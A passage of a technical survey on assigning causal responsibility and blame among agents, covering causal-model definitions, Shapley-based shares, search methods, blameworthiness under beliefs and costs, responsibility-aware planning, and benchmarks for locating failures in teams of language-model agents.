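Each $c$ is one way to prevent the harm, consisting of a cause, a contingency and the alternative actions. As before, $m_c$ counts agent $i$'s actions in the cause, and $w_c$ counts its actions in the contingency. The weights $b_c$ determine how much each way contributes, and they can differ between agents. Both assassins now score 1.

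The formula also averages over causes, whereas Chockler and Halpern use only the best one, and this changes the corridor scores. With equal weights, A takes part in one of the two causes in case one and in two of the three pairs in case two.

| | Chockler-Halpern | Revised, equal weights | Shapley share of the penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: A or B | 1 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Case one: C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
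| Case two: each robot | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3.33 |

In these two cases, the revised scores are proportional to the Shapley values. This does not hold in general, because the revised score also depends on contingencies and the choice of weights.

The correction covers only an agent's own backup plans. Suppose a second assassin would poison the water if the first had not. The first assassin then scores 1/2, because somebody else would carry out the backup plan, and the second scores 0. A company that owned both agents could halve its total score by giving the backup plan to a different agent. An investigator could prevent this by treating agents with the same owner as a single agent.

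### How often the older definitions go wrong

The poisoning examples are invented to expose a fault. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic tested how often the fault occurs elsewhere, using a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players starts with cards numbered 1 to $N$. In every round, a prize card is revealed, each player plays a card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. Two players were the agents under investigation and followed simple fixed rules. The other two chose partly at random and counted as part of the environment. For each $N$ from 4 to 8, they took 50 games that the agents failed to win and looked for causes involving at most four changed actions.

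The two agents had six cards each and took 12 actions per game. In at least half of the games, the Halpern-Pearl definition included two or more actions that violated the eligibility condition, and the but-for definition included three or more such actions. Most games had at least 13 Halpern-Pearl causes, and in most games four or more of them violated minimality. The but-for definition always satisfies minimality.

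Correcting these faults changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest change was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the scoring method. These percentages add the absolute changes for both agents, so 112 per cent means a combined change of 1.12 when each score runs from 0 to 1. They come from the most affected game for each method, so a typical game may have changed much less. The Chockler-Halpern score was the most sensitive to eligibility faults, but correcting the minimality faults changed it in only 1 of the 250 games, probably because it uses only the best cause for each agent.

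The choice of weights can matter as much as the definition of a cause. In one game with five cards, the prizes appeared in descending order and everybody matched every prize, so the game ended in a 0-0 draw. The paper lists 19 ways the agents could have won. The scores below are calculated from that list.

| Scoring method | Agent 0 | Agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler-Halpern | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Revised, each cause counts once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
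| Revised, each cause counts once per set of alternative actions | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Revised, all 19 ways count equally | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Revised, weighted by the improvement in the score | 0.29 | 0.66 |

Agent 0 has twice the responsibility of Agent 1 on the first line and less than half on the last. Agent 0 could have won the game by changing a single card, which is the deciding fact under Chockler and Halpern's definition. Agent 1 had more ways to win, often by larger margins. Someone has to decide how to weigh these facts before the investigation starts, or an interested party can choose the weights afterwards.

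### Searching for causes

Finding exact causes is computationally intractable in general. If two agents play ten cards each, they take 20 actions in total. That gives 4,845 possible sets of four actions, and each action in a set can have several alternatives. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) look for a good approximation with a limited amount of computation. They suggest uses such as warehouse robots and traffic lights. If a driver waits too long at one junction, the mistake may have been an earlier decision by the agent controlling the lights at another.

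RA-MCTS adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore mainly the branches that have done best so far. To build each path down the tree, the program chooses a time, an agent and an alternative action, then either stops or adds a later change. At the end of the path, it runs the model with those changes and checks whether they prevent the harm.

The program prunes sets of changes that cannot be minimal. If changing A's and B's shelves clears the corridor, it doesn't need to try changing A's, B's and C's. It also takes the agents in turn, and on each pass favours branches likely to raise the current agent's score. Otherwise, it might find every cause that involves one agent and miss those that involve another.

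A set that looks minimal may not be, because RA-MCTS may find a smaller one later. When that happens, it removes the larger set and that set's influence on the rest of the search.

The researchers tested the method on team Goofspiel and two other card games, Euchre and Spades. The table compares the number of simulated steps for games with ten cards each.

| Game | RA-MCTS, most steps needed to reach the exact scores | Exhaustive search, steps for one game |
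|---|---|---|
| Euchre | 420,000 | Up to more than 10 billion |
| Spades | 350,000 | Up to more than 6.2 billion |

The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because an exhaustive search can also find the right scores early and then spend its remaining steps confirming that nothing better exists. RA-MCTS can find the right scores but cannot prove that they are right. When the researchers instead compared how soon each method reached the right scores, RA-MCTS needed almost five times fewer steps than a brute-force search of the same tree in one setting, and at least 30 per cent fewer in several others. In the largest Goofspiel games, with 13 cards, 96 per cent of its runs found the target scores. These targets were only lower bounds on the true scores, which would have taken too much computation to calculate.

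When the context is unknown, the program draws ten possible contexts that fit the recorded game, calculates the scores for each and averages them. More than three quarters of the runs came within 0.25 of the correct score for every agent, but 0.25 is a large error on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra computation does not always help. In many games the scores were still wrong after the search had solved most of the sampled contexts, because the record did not contain enough information about the random events.

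### Effects that pass through other agents

A change in what one agent does can prevent a harm directly or by leading another agent to act differently. A degree of responsibility does not distinguish between the two. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study the difference in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician accepts it or chooses another.

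Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. The reason may be that E is the better treatment. It may also be that the clinician would have overridden E and chosen something better still, in which case the AI would deserve little credit for the patient's survival.

To measure the part that passes through the clinician, the method compares three runs in the same context:

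- **The recorded run.** The AI recommends C, and everybody acts as they did.
- **The changed run.** The AI recommends E, and both agents respond naturally from then on. The program notes what the clinician does at each step.
- **The mixed run.** The AI repeats all its recorded actions, including C, while the clinician takes the actions noted in the changed run.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the mixed run and the recorded run. Simpler methods that trace paths through a causal diagram use only two runs, and can give a nonzero effect through the clinician even when the clinician never overrides the AI. Using three runs correctly gives an effect of zero in that case.

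The researchers examined 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of avoiding a failure by at least 0.8. They varied the clinician's trust in the AI from 0 to 1. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. For those actions, most of the benefit could have come from changes in the clinician's decisions. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, so an auditor could also use this average to estimate how much the clinician relied on the AI.

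In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's warehouse, this kind of effect is zero, because the robots don't respond to each other. It would matter if the robots coordinated while they worked, or if a human supervisor redirected them.

### Dividing an effect between agents and surroundings

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of changing an action into parts. In its main example, a patient's treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success.

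The method first imagines that the clinician and the AI make all the later decisions they would have made after this change, but that the patient receives the original treatment at step 10. The chance of success is then about 0.374. This is the part of the effect that passes through the agents' later decisions. The remaining 0.446 depends on the new treatment reaching the patient:

$$0.82 = 0.374 + 0.446.$$

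So 45.6 per cent of the effect passes through the agents and 54.4 per cent through the patient's condition. One could instead measure the patient's part separately, by changing the treatment and holding all later decisions fixed. The two parts would then not generally add up to the total, because how well a treatment works can depend on what the doctors do next.

The method then uses the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between them. This is necessary because the effects through the AI and through the clinician, measured separately, can differ from their combined effect by up to 95 per cent. In the example, the AI's share is about 26.5 per cent of the whole effect and the clinician's is about 19.1 per cent. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should receive only 73.5 per cent of the blame for the action, which is what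 remains after subtracting the AI's share.

The method divides the patient's part among the later states by how much knowing the random events at each step would improve the prediction. Nearly all of it went to step 13. An investigator can use this to see which moment to examine, but the shares measure uncertainty more than causal importance. A step can be essential to the patient's recovery and still get no share if its result was certain.

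Another experiment shows a limit of the shares assigned to agents. A language model instructed two simulated actors to collect and deliver objects. When the researchers made one actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model sent that actor to a different destination. The method assigned the actor the whole effect that passed through the agents, and the language model none of it, because only the actor could change the environment directly. That result is reasonable if the investigator wants to know whose movements changed the outcome, but misleading if the question is who gave the order.

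### Several causal models can fit the same records

All these methods need a causal model, but records of what happened are usually not enough to determine which model is right. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability.

Suppose A and B cause a blockage only if A's large shelf snags on the wall and traps B behind it. The shelf has snagged on 50 per cent of recorded fast trips and 30 per cent of recorded slow ones. On the day of the blockage, A drove fast and the shelf snagged. Would the shelf have snagged if A had driven slowly?

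Imagine 100 trips, each with its own random bumps and wobbles. On 50 of them the shelf would snag at high speed, and on 30 it would snag at low speed. The records don't show on how many trips it would snag at both speeds.

| Causal model | Trips that snag at both speeds | Chance that driving slowly would have prevented this snag |
|---|---|---|
| Slow trips snag only on bumps that would also catch a fast shelf | 30 | 40% |
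| Snags at the two speeds are unrelated | 15 | 70% |
| Fast shelves wobble, slow ones catch in a groove, and no trip has both problems | 0 | 100% |

If A's speed is the only thing anybody could have changed, A's expected degree of responsibility is 0.4, 0.7 or 1. More data of the same kind would not show which value is correct. Even a controlled experiment would only measure the 50 and 30 per cent more precisely, because A cannot make the same trip at both speeds.

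The usual reply is to choose a plausible kind of model. Oberst and Sontag introduced a popular one in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), and both the Goofspiel experiment and RA-MCTS use it. The model gives every possible next state $s$ its own random number $U_s$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks

$$S_t = \arg\max_s\,[\,\log P(s \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}) + U_s\,].$$

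This reproduces the recorded probabilities exactly. A counterfactual run keeps the random numbers and replaces the probabilities with those for the alternative action.

Gumbel-max models satisfy a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can change from $s$ to $s'$ only if the alternative action makes $s'$ more likely relative to $s$. Driving slowly makes a clear trip more likely and a snag less likely, so a trip that was clear at high speed must stay clear at low speed. Every trip that snags at low speed would therefore also have snagged at high speed, and the answer is 40 per cent.

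Stability excludes some strange verdicts, such as that a careful action turned a safe trip into an accident when it only made accidents less likely. But the groove in the table is physically possible, and a Gumbel-max model would rule it out without anybody inspecting the wall. It would also give A the lowest of the three scores. *Agent-Specific Effects* points out that stability alone does not settle the answer in general. When there are more than two outcomes, several models may be stable, and the Gumbel-max formula chooses among them. The reply therefore makes a consistent calculation possible, but it does not show that the verdict is true.

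The two later papers by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues use a different assumption, noise monotonicity. The investigator orders the possible outcomes, and a higher noise value may never move the outcome down that order. This is enough to identify the counterfactual. However, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the behaviour of any system they consider, whatever order the investigator chooses, so the records can never show that the order is wrong.

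In a simulation where the true model was known, a wrong order could cause large errors, although reversing the correct order caused only small ones. In the sepsis simulation, where the true model was unknown, five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar overall patterns. Average patterns may therefore be fairly reliable even if the result for a single patient is not.

Another approach is to report a range. For A's snag, the chance that driving slowly would have helped is between 40 and 100 per cent. If the records are sparse and the snag rate for slow trips could be from 20 to 40 per cent, the range widens to between 20 and 100 per cent. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, derive formulas for ranges that cover both kinds of uncertainty. They then look for the fewest changes to the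 actions that would have led to a good result even in the worst case.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that such ranges are often so wide that they include everything from 0 to 1, and that they get wider over several steps. To narrow them, Lally and colleagues assume stability and that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual run. The second assumption alone would lower the top of A's range from 100 to 70 per cent, since the chance of a slow snag would have to stay at 30 per cent or more. Their ranges are valid for every causal model that meets these assumptions, but not for the groove. The method also deals with one decision-maker at a time, so dividing responsibility would take a further step.

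If software agents run in a simulator that saves its random numbers, an investigator can rerun the same events instead of guessing the context. For physical robots, a log can record positions and commands, but not every bump the shelf would have hit at a different speed.

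## Responsibility that depends on what agents knew and could do

Replaying the log can show that A's large shelf helped to block the corridor, but not whether A was at fault, because that depends on what A believed at the time and how much longer a detour would have taken.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from a score that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed for a single agent. They represent the agent's beliefs as a set of causal models with their contexts, each with a probability. These beliefs determine how likely the agent thought the harm was after each action open to it. If the agent took action $a$ and could have taken $a'$, its blameworthiness relative to $a'$ is

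$$\max\big(0,\;P(\text{harm} \mid a) - P(\text{harm} \mid a')\big)\cdot\frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of an action. The balance parameter $N$ is larger than any of these costs and determines how much cost reduces the agent's blame. The agent's overall score is the highest value for any alternative. If the agent could have prevented the harm only by giving up its life, the second factor is close to zero, and so is the blame.

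Suppose that in case two a robot loses 2 points by taking a detour and $N = 20$, so the second factor is 0.9. A enters, believing that each of the other two robots will take the detour with probability $q$. A's choice matters only if exactly one of them enters, which has probability $2q(1-q)$.

| A's belief that each other robot will go round | Chance that A's choice is decisive | A's blameworthiness |
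|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, A has no blame because it expected to be alone in the corridor, which seems right. In the first row, A has no blame because it was sure that the others would block the corridor anyway. If each of the three robots believed this about the other two, none of them has any blame for a blockage that they all expected.

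The formula works with any set of beliefs, so a judge can replace an agent's actual beliefs with the ones it should have had. This is how Friedenberg and Halpern deal with a drunk driver who thought it was safe to drive. Replacing beliefs doesn't help in the first row, because the robots' predictions were correct.

### Blaming a group for not coordinating

Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the problem with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish, the fish die out. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so they all do.

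The paper gives no figures for this example, so suppose each fisherman thinks every other fisherman has a 30 per cent chance of overfishing. His own choice is decisive only if exactly 9 of the other 99 overfish, which has a probability of about 4 in 10 million. His blameworthiness is therefore almost zero, even though the fishermen as a group destroyed their fishery.

The solution is to score the group as well, by what it could have achieved through coordination. Let $E_1$ be the probability distribution over causal models that describes what was likely to happen, and let $E_2$ be one that the group $G$ could have brought about. The group's blameworthiness is

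$$\max_{E_2}\;\max\big(0,\;P_{E_1}(\text{harm}) - P_{E_2}(\text{harm})\big)\cdot\frac{N - \max(c(G,E_2) - c(G,E_1),\,0)}{N}.$$

The cost now includes the effort of coordinating. A full model would need to include every way of coordinating, such as lobbying politicians for a catch limit. Friedenberg and Halpern consider such a model too difficult, so they assign a cost directly to each distribution the group could have reached.

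Suppose the fishermen could have installed sensors that lowered everyone's chance of overfishing to 5 per cent, at a cost of a tenth of $N$. The probability of losing the fish would have dropped from almost 1 to 0.028. The group's blameworthiness is therefore $0.972 \times 0.9$, or about 0.87. If the fishermen had no common language and no practical way to reach an agreement, their blameworthiness would be close to zero.

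The Shapley value then divides the group's score among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite a proof by Young that no other rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that an agent's share cannot fall if the agent adds at least as much as before to the blame of every group. With the sensors, each fisherman's share is about 0.009. The 100 shares add up to 0.87, whereas the fishermen's individual scores add up to about 0.00004.

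Some philosophers would object to dividing the score at all. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and not from any one of them. Courts sometimes apply joint and several liability, which lets the injured party recover full damages from any one defendant. Friedenberg and Halpern think this rule reflects considerations other than blameworthiness.

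In case two, suppose A is sure that B and C will enter. Any two robots could clear the corridor by going round, which would lose 4 points plus any points lost in agreeing to do so. If agreeing loses no points, the group's score is $16/20 = 0.8$ and each robot's share is 0.27. If agreeing loses 12 points, the group's score is 0.2 and each share is 0.07. A company could therefore lower its robots' blame by leaving out their radios, unless the investigator also treats that decision as an action and asks who made it.

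### Seven voters with different beliefs

Friedenberg and Halpern calculate scores for a committee of seven. A bill needs four yes votes and fails because five members vote no. Member 1, who voted no, thought that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also thought that any $n$ members could apply social pressure at a cost of $100n$, which would raise everyone's chance of voting yes by $5n$ percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000.

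Given these beliefs, the whole committee's best option was for all seven members to apply pressure while member 1 still voted no. This would have raised the bill's chance of passing by 0.453 at a cost of 700. The paper doesn't state the value of $N$, but the published scores fit $N = 5{,}000$, which gives a group score of $0.453 \times 0.86 = 0.390$.

| Member | How her case differs from member 1's | Group's score | Her own score |
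|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds $3n$ points instead of $5n$ | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs $150n$ instead of $100n$ | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | The others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 3 has less faith in social pressure than member 1 does. This lowers the group's score but slightly raises her own, since her vote matters more when the group can do less. Member 6 voted yes but still gets some blame, because she could have pressured the others.

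Each row of the table uses that member's own beliefs and costs, so the individual scores are not shares of one total. Members 1 and 5 cast the same vote at the same cost, but member 5 has 70 per cent more blame because she was more pessimistic about the others. To get shares that add up, an investigator has to choose one set of beliefs for everybody, such as what a reasonable member would have thought. A group of robots from different manufacturers would likewise need an agreed set of beliefs before an incident.

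### When a team plan fails

In Friedenberg and Halpern's model, each agent acts only once. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) covers plans with many steps, where one agent's failure can prevent another from starting. A team plan lists the tasks, assigns an agent to each and specifies their order. For example, one contractor has to lay cables before another surfaces the road.

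The method translates the plan into a structural causal model with true-or-false variables. For a task $t$ assigned to agent $a$, the main equation is

$$\text{performed}(t) = \text{enabled}(t) \wedge \text{intends}_a(t).$$

A task is enabled if earlier tasks have established its preconditions and no other task has since undone them. The investigator then looks for causes of the plan's failure among the agents' intentions, using the definitions of cause and degree of responsibility that Halpern and Chockler developed for single events.

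Suppose contractor 2 has to do preparatory work, then contractor 1 has to lay the cables, and finally contractor 2 has to surface the road. None of this happens. Contractor 2 could have done both of its tasks, so it must have been unwilling. But nobody can tell whether contractor 1 would have laid the cables, because contractor 2 never did the preparatory work.

| | Contractor 1's responsibility | Contractor 2's responsibility |
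|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 was willing | 0 | 1 |
| Contractor 1 was unwilling | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 30% chance that contractor 1 was unwilling | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last row gives the expected degree of responsibility, which Alechina and colleagues call the degree of blame. They suggest that an investigator might assume agents were willing unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under that assumption, contractor 1 would get no blame. Unlike blameworthiness, the degree of blame does not depend on cost. The model also assumes that agents are able to do their tasks, so a contractor whose digger broke down counts as unwilling.

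None of the equations contains a negation, so performing more tasks never makes the plan fail. Models with this property are called monotone, and a program can find a cause in them quickly. It first marks every failed step as successful, then undoes these changes one at a time, restoring a change only if the plan fails without it. The changes that remain are a cause.

The corridor is monotone too, because adding a large shelf never clears a blockage. In case two, the program starts with all three robots out of the corridor. It puts A back, and the corridor remains clear. Adding either B or C would then block it, so both stay out. The cause is therefore that B and C entered. Taking the robots in a different order could give a different pair.

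Finding one cause is easy, but an agent's degree of responsibility depends on the smallest cause that includes its actions, so the program may have to compare many causes. Alechina and colleagues show that deciding whether the degree reaches a given level is NP-complete in monotone models. In general causal models it is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that computer scientists believe is harder. Calculating the degree takes polynomial time if there is only one way to enable each task. The corridor does not meet this condition, because any of three pairs can block it. If B waited whenever it saw A in the corridor, the equations would need a negation, and the results for monotone models would not apply.

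These definitions also assume that the agents have agreed to a plan and that someone failed to carry it out. In the planning papers, the robots have no agreement about the corridor, and they block it by doing what their tasks require. An operator would have to add a rule about the corridor to the plan before using this method to blame any robot for breaking it.

### Responsibility before and after the event

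*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) represents a situation as an extensive form game, a tree of all possible sequences of moves that also marks which points a player cannot tell apart. It distinguishes forward responsibility, which concerns what a coalition could guarantee from the start, from two kinds of backward responsibility for harm that has occurred.

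Suppose all three robots have large shelves. C decides first and stays in its dock, and then A and B drive in and block the corridor. The three definitions give different answers about A alone.

| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | Does A alone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | A could have ruled out a blockage from the start | No, since B and C might both have entered |
| Strategic backward | At some point in the run, A could have ruled it out given what A knew | Only if A knew that C had stayed in its dock |
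| Causal backward | A could have prevented it, given what the others did | Yes |

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) reports that causal backward responsibility matches but-for causes and describes a translation between the two. This form of responsibility suits an investigator who wants to know what the outcome depended on. Strategic backward responsibility is closer to fault, because it doesn't require an agent to have acted on information it lacked.

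Forward responsibility is more useful to a designer. Any two of the three robots can prevent a blockage by both staying out, so a designer who controls only two can still guarantee a clear corridor. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) proposes a stricter notion, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it was able from the start to bring that outcome about. No robot in the corridor example meets this condition, because none can cause a blockage alone.

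### Avoiding responsibility in advance

A robot could also use responsibility to choose its plan. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, define three kinds of responsibility for a harm that was not inevitable:

- **Active responsibility.** The agent's own plan guaranteed the harm, whatever the others did.
- **Passive responsibility.** The harm occurred, and the agent could have prevented it if everybody else had acted as they did.
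- **Contributive responsibility.** The agent belongs to a group whose plans guaranteed the harm, and the plans of the group's other members would not have guaranteed it.

In their example, three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. This has the same structure as case two. No man alone guaranteed the result or could have prevented it, so none has active or passive responsibility. All three have contributive responsibility, because any two were enough but one was not.

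Before acting, an agent doesn't know what the others will do. It anticipates a kind of responsibility if its plan would make it responsible in that sense under at least one combination of the others' possible plans and a starting situation it considers possible. An agent anticipates contributive responsibility exactly when it anticipates passive responsibility.

Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent follows a plan for which it anticipates no passive responsibility, the agents avoid the harm unless it was inevitable. They don't need to communicate. The proof starts by supposing that an avoidable harm occurred anyway:

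1. The plans of all the agents together guaranteed the harm. Take agents out of this group one at a time until the remaining plans no longer guarantee it.
2. The last agent taken out has contributive responsibility. Call it agent $i$.
3. Since the remaining plans don't guarantee the harm, the agents outside the group could have acted in a way that let $i$ prevent it.
4. In that possible case, $i$'s actual plan would still have led to the harm, so $i$ would have had passive responsibility. It should have anticipated this, which contradicts the starting assumption.

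To check an agent's plan, a program can run two copies of the world. The agent follows its intended plan in one copy and an alternative in the other, while all other agents act the same in both. If the program finds a case in which only the intended plan leads to harm, the agent anticipates passive responsibility. This check is NP-complete. Parker and colleagues outline how existing planning software could do it, but they report no experiments.

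### Trading responsibility for reward

Avoiding all anticipated responsibility leaves no room for compromise. Mu and Najib instead treat responsibility as a cost. Each agent $i$ maximises

$$u_i = \text{expected reward}_i - \lambda D_i,$$

where $D_i$ is its Shapley share of the responsibility and $\lambda$ is a weight. They look for a Nash equilibrium, and show that for harms that consist of reaching a bad state, finding one requires only a polynomial amount of memory.

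In their snowy junction example, the first car's responsibility is 0.64 if neither car brakes. If only the first car brakes, its responsibility falls to zero. With $\lambda = 10$, braking therefore raises the first car's reward by 6.4 points, on top of any effect on its other rewards. Someone still has to choose $\lambda$, the difficulty that lexicographic planning was meant to avoid.

Mu and Najib report an equilibrium for the junction in which one car brakes 42 per cent of the time and the other 62.5 per cent. This result is unreliable because it relies on a formula that gives a crash probability of zero when neither car brakes, whereas their earlier example correctly gives 1. The general method does not depend on this mistake.

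In a 2025 paper, *Responsibility-Aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu, Najib and Oren had already studied strategies that take responsibility into account. The paper builds on the active and passive responsibility that Parker and colleagues used. Mu and Najib say that this earlier approach did not use counterfactual reasoning or guarantee a fair division of responsibility.

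### Which definitions clear the corridor in case two

The table applies each definition to the three robots in case two. Each robot can enter or go round, and it loses 2 points if it goes round. In the first four rows, each robot puts avoiding responsibility or blame ahead of keeping those 2 points. In the rows on blameworthiness, each robot expects the other two to enter.

| What each robot minimises or avoids | Robots that go round | Corridor |
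|---|---|---|
| Individual blameworthiness | 0 | Blocked |
| Anticipated active responsibility | 0 | Blocked |
| Anticipated passive or contributive responsibility | 3 | Clear |
| Share of group blameworthiness, if agreeing is cheap | 3 | Clear |
| Mu and Najib's combined cost, with $\lambda$ above 6 and no random choices | 2 | Clear |

Avoiding active responsibility fails because entering the corridor never guarantees a blockage, but avoiding passive responsibility succeeds. A has to consider every possible case, including one in which B enters and C goes round. In that case A's choice would decide whether there is a blockage, so A anticipates responsibility if it enters. It anticipates none if it goes round, because entering would not prevent a blockage in any case. A difference reward doesn't capture this because it is based only on what B and C do under their current policies.

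The guarantee holds only if every robot follows the rule. In this example, one robot can ignore it without causing harm because it will be alone in the corridor, but if two ignore it, they will block the corridor. The robots must also know that two large shelves cause a blockage, which the robots in the planning papers do not know at first. Somebody must therefore measure the joint harm before the robots can anticipate responsibility for it.

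The theorem also requires each robot to have a plan that carries no anticipated passive responsibility, but such a plan may not exist. Suppose A and B must each use either the north or the south corridor. Whichever A chooses, B might choose the same one, and A could then have prevented the blockage by choosing the other. Every plan therefore carries some anticipated passive responsibility, so the theorem does not apply. Parker and colleagues prove that an agent can always avoid anticipating active responsibility if such responsibility also requires the agent to know that its plan guarantees the harm. But as case two shows, avoiding it is not enough to prevent a joint harm. A convention that A always goes north and B always goes south would solve the corridor problem by ruling out the combinations that cause a blockage.

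Even when it works, the rule is very cautious. All three robots go round the corridor, although one could have used it safely. In a large warehouse, a robot with a large shelf would avoid any corridor that another such robot could enter, however unlikely that was. Parker and colleagues would prefer to count only harms that are reasonably likely, but their model has no probabilities.

Group blameworthiness keeps the robots out of the corridor only if they could have coordinated without losing too many points. With $N = 20$ and free communication, A's share is 0.27 if it enters and zero if it goes round, so A goes round. If agreeing on two detours had lost the robots 16 points or more, A's share would be zero either way, and the robots would have no reason to go round. The score therefore works best for robots that could easily have agreed on who goes first.

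Mu and Najib's method can do better because it weighs the detours against the responsibility. If all three robots enter the corridor, each has a third of the responsibility, and a robot that leaves reduces its own share to zero. It gains by leaving if $\lambda/3$ is more than the 2 points it loses by taking a detour, so $\lambda$ must be above 6. The two robots still in the corridor then have half the responsibility each, and one of them gains by leaving too. The last robot has no reason to leave. If $\lambda$ is between 4 and 6, having one robot in the corridor is still stable, but so is the blockage with all three there. Below 4, only the blockage is stable.

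These outcomes assume that each robot's choice is fixed and that the robots have settled which one goes through. Three identical robots that cannot communicate might instead each enter at random with the same probability. With $\lambda = 10$, there is an equilibrium in which each robot enters about 24 per cent of the time, and they block the corridor about 14 per cent of the time.

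## Finding the responsible agent in teams of language models

The methods so far need a list of states and a description of how actions change the state, and a team of language models has neither. Its agents exchange messages and call tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so the closest equivalent to a state is everything written so far plus whatever the tools have changed. These states can't be listed in advance. To find the responsible agent, an investigator can either read the log, which records the messages and tool calls in order, or run the team again with something changed.

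### Reading the log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed tasks, 126 from algorithm-generated teams and 58 from hand-crafted ones. Annotators marked the decisive error in each log and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition is counterfactual, but the annotators applied it by reading the logs.

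The benchmark compares three ways of using a language model as the judge. The judge can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it finds a mistake, or use binary search, repeatedly narrowing the log to the half it picks as containing the mistake. For a log of 64 steps, binary search takes six questions and the step-by-step method takes up to 64. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step where the mistake occurred, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

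Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step where it erred, because there are far fewer agents than steps. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read each hand-crafted log whole and named the right agent in 59.77 per cent of them, but the right step in 6.90 per cent. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason, which is little help to someone trying to fix the team.

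Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the three procedures with newer models and added their own method. DeFA first records which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces the source and spread of each error, and asks a model to choose the decisive step. In one log, a web-browsing agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, an assistant overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the count given at step 19 is wrong. The links between these steps lead from the wrong count back to step 16.

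The table shows accuracy on Who&When with the model GLM-5.2 as the judge.

| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA's main advantage is in finding the exact step, since reading the whole log gets within three steps of it almost as often as DeFA does. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but hid the links from the final judge, exact accuracy fell to 40.2 per cent. DeFA found the right step in only 17.2 per cent of long logs, those with 33 to 130 steps.

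A method can reach some of these scores without reading the logs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compare judges with rules that use only a step's position. Always naming the last step is right for 12 per cent of the hand-crafted logs, which beats the 8.8 per cent that the benchmark's creators reported for that group. For the logs from algorithm-built teams, always naming the first step is right 15.9 per cent of the time, while the best published method reaches 51.6 per cent, so the better methods do get useful information from the text.

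*Who&When Pro* (2026) instead creates labelled failures by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, injecting an error and letting the run fail, so the decisive step is known by construction. It contains 12,326 such failures. On 300 of the text logs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3 per cent of the time, and it identified the right agent in 85.4 per cent of the 89 logs that Deng and colleagues scored for this. These logs tend to be shorter, which probably explains part of the improvement. Each also has one injected error in a run that had been going well, so a high score is weak evidence that a method can assign blame for harm that several agents cause together.

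A diagnosis can also change what agents do next. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise the written instructions that agents follow in spreadsheet tasks. Accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original system's own diagnoses. Of the methods here, this is the most similar to replanning with a local penalty, although the agents receive an explanation instead of a number.

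### Running the team again with one step changed

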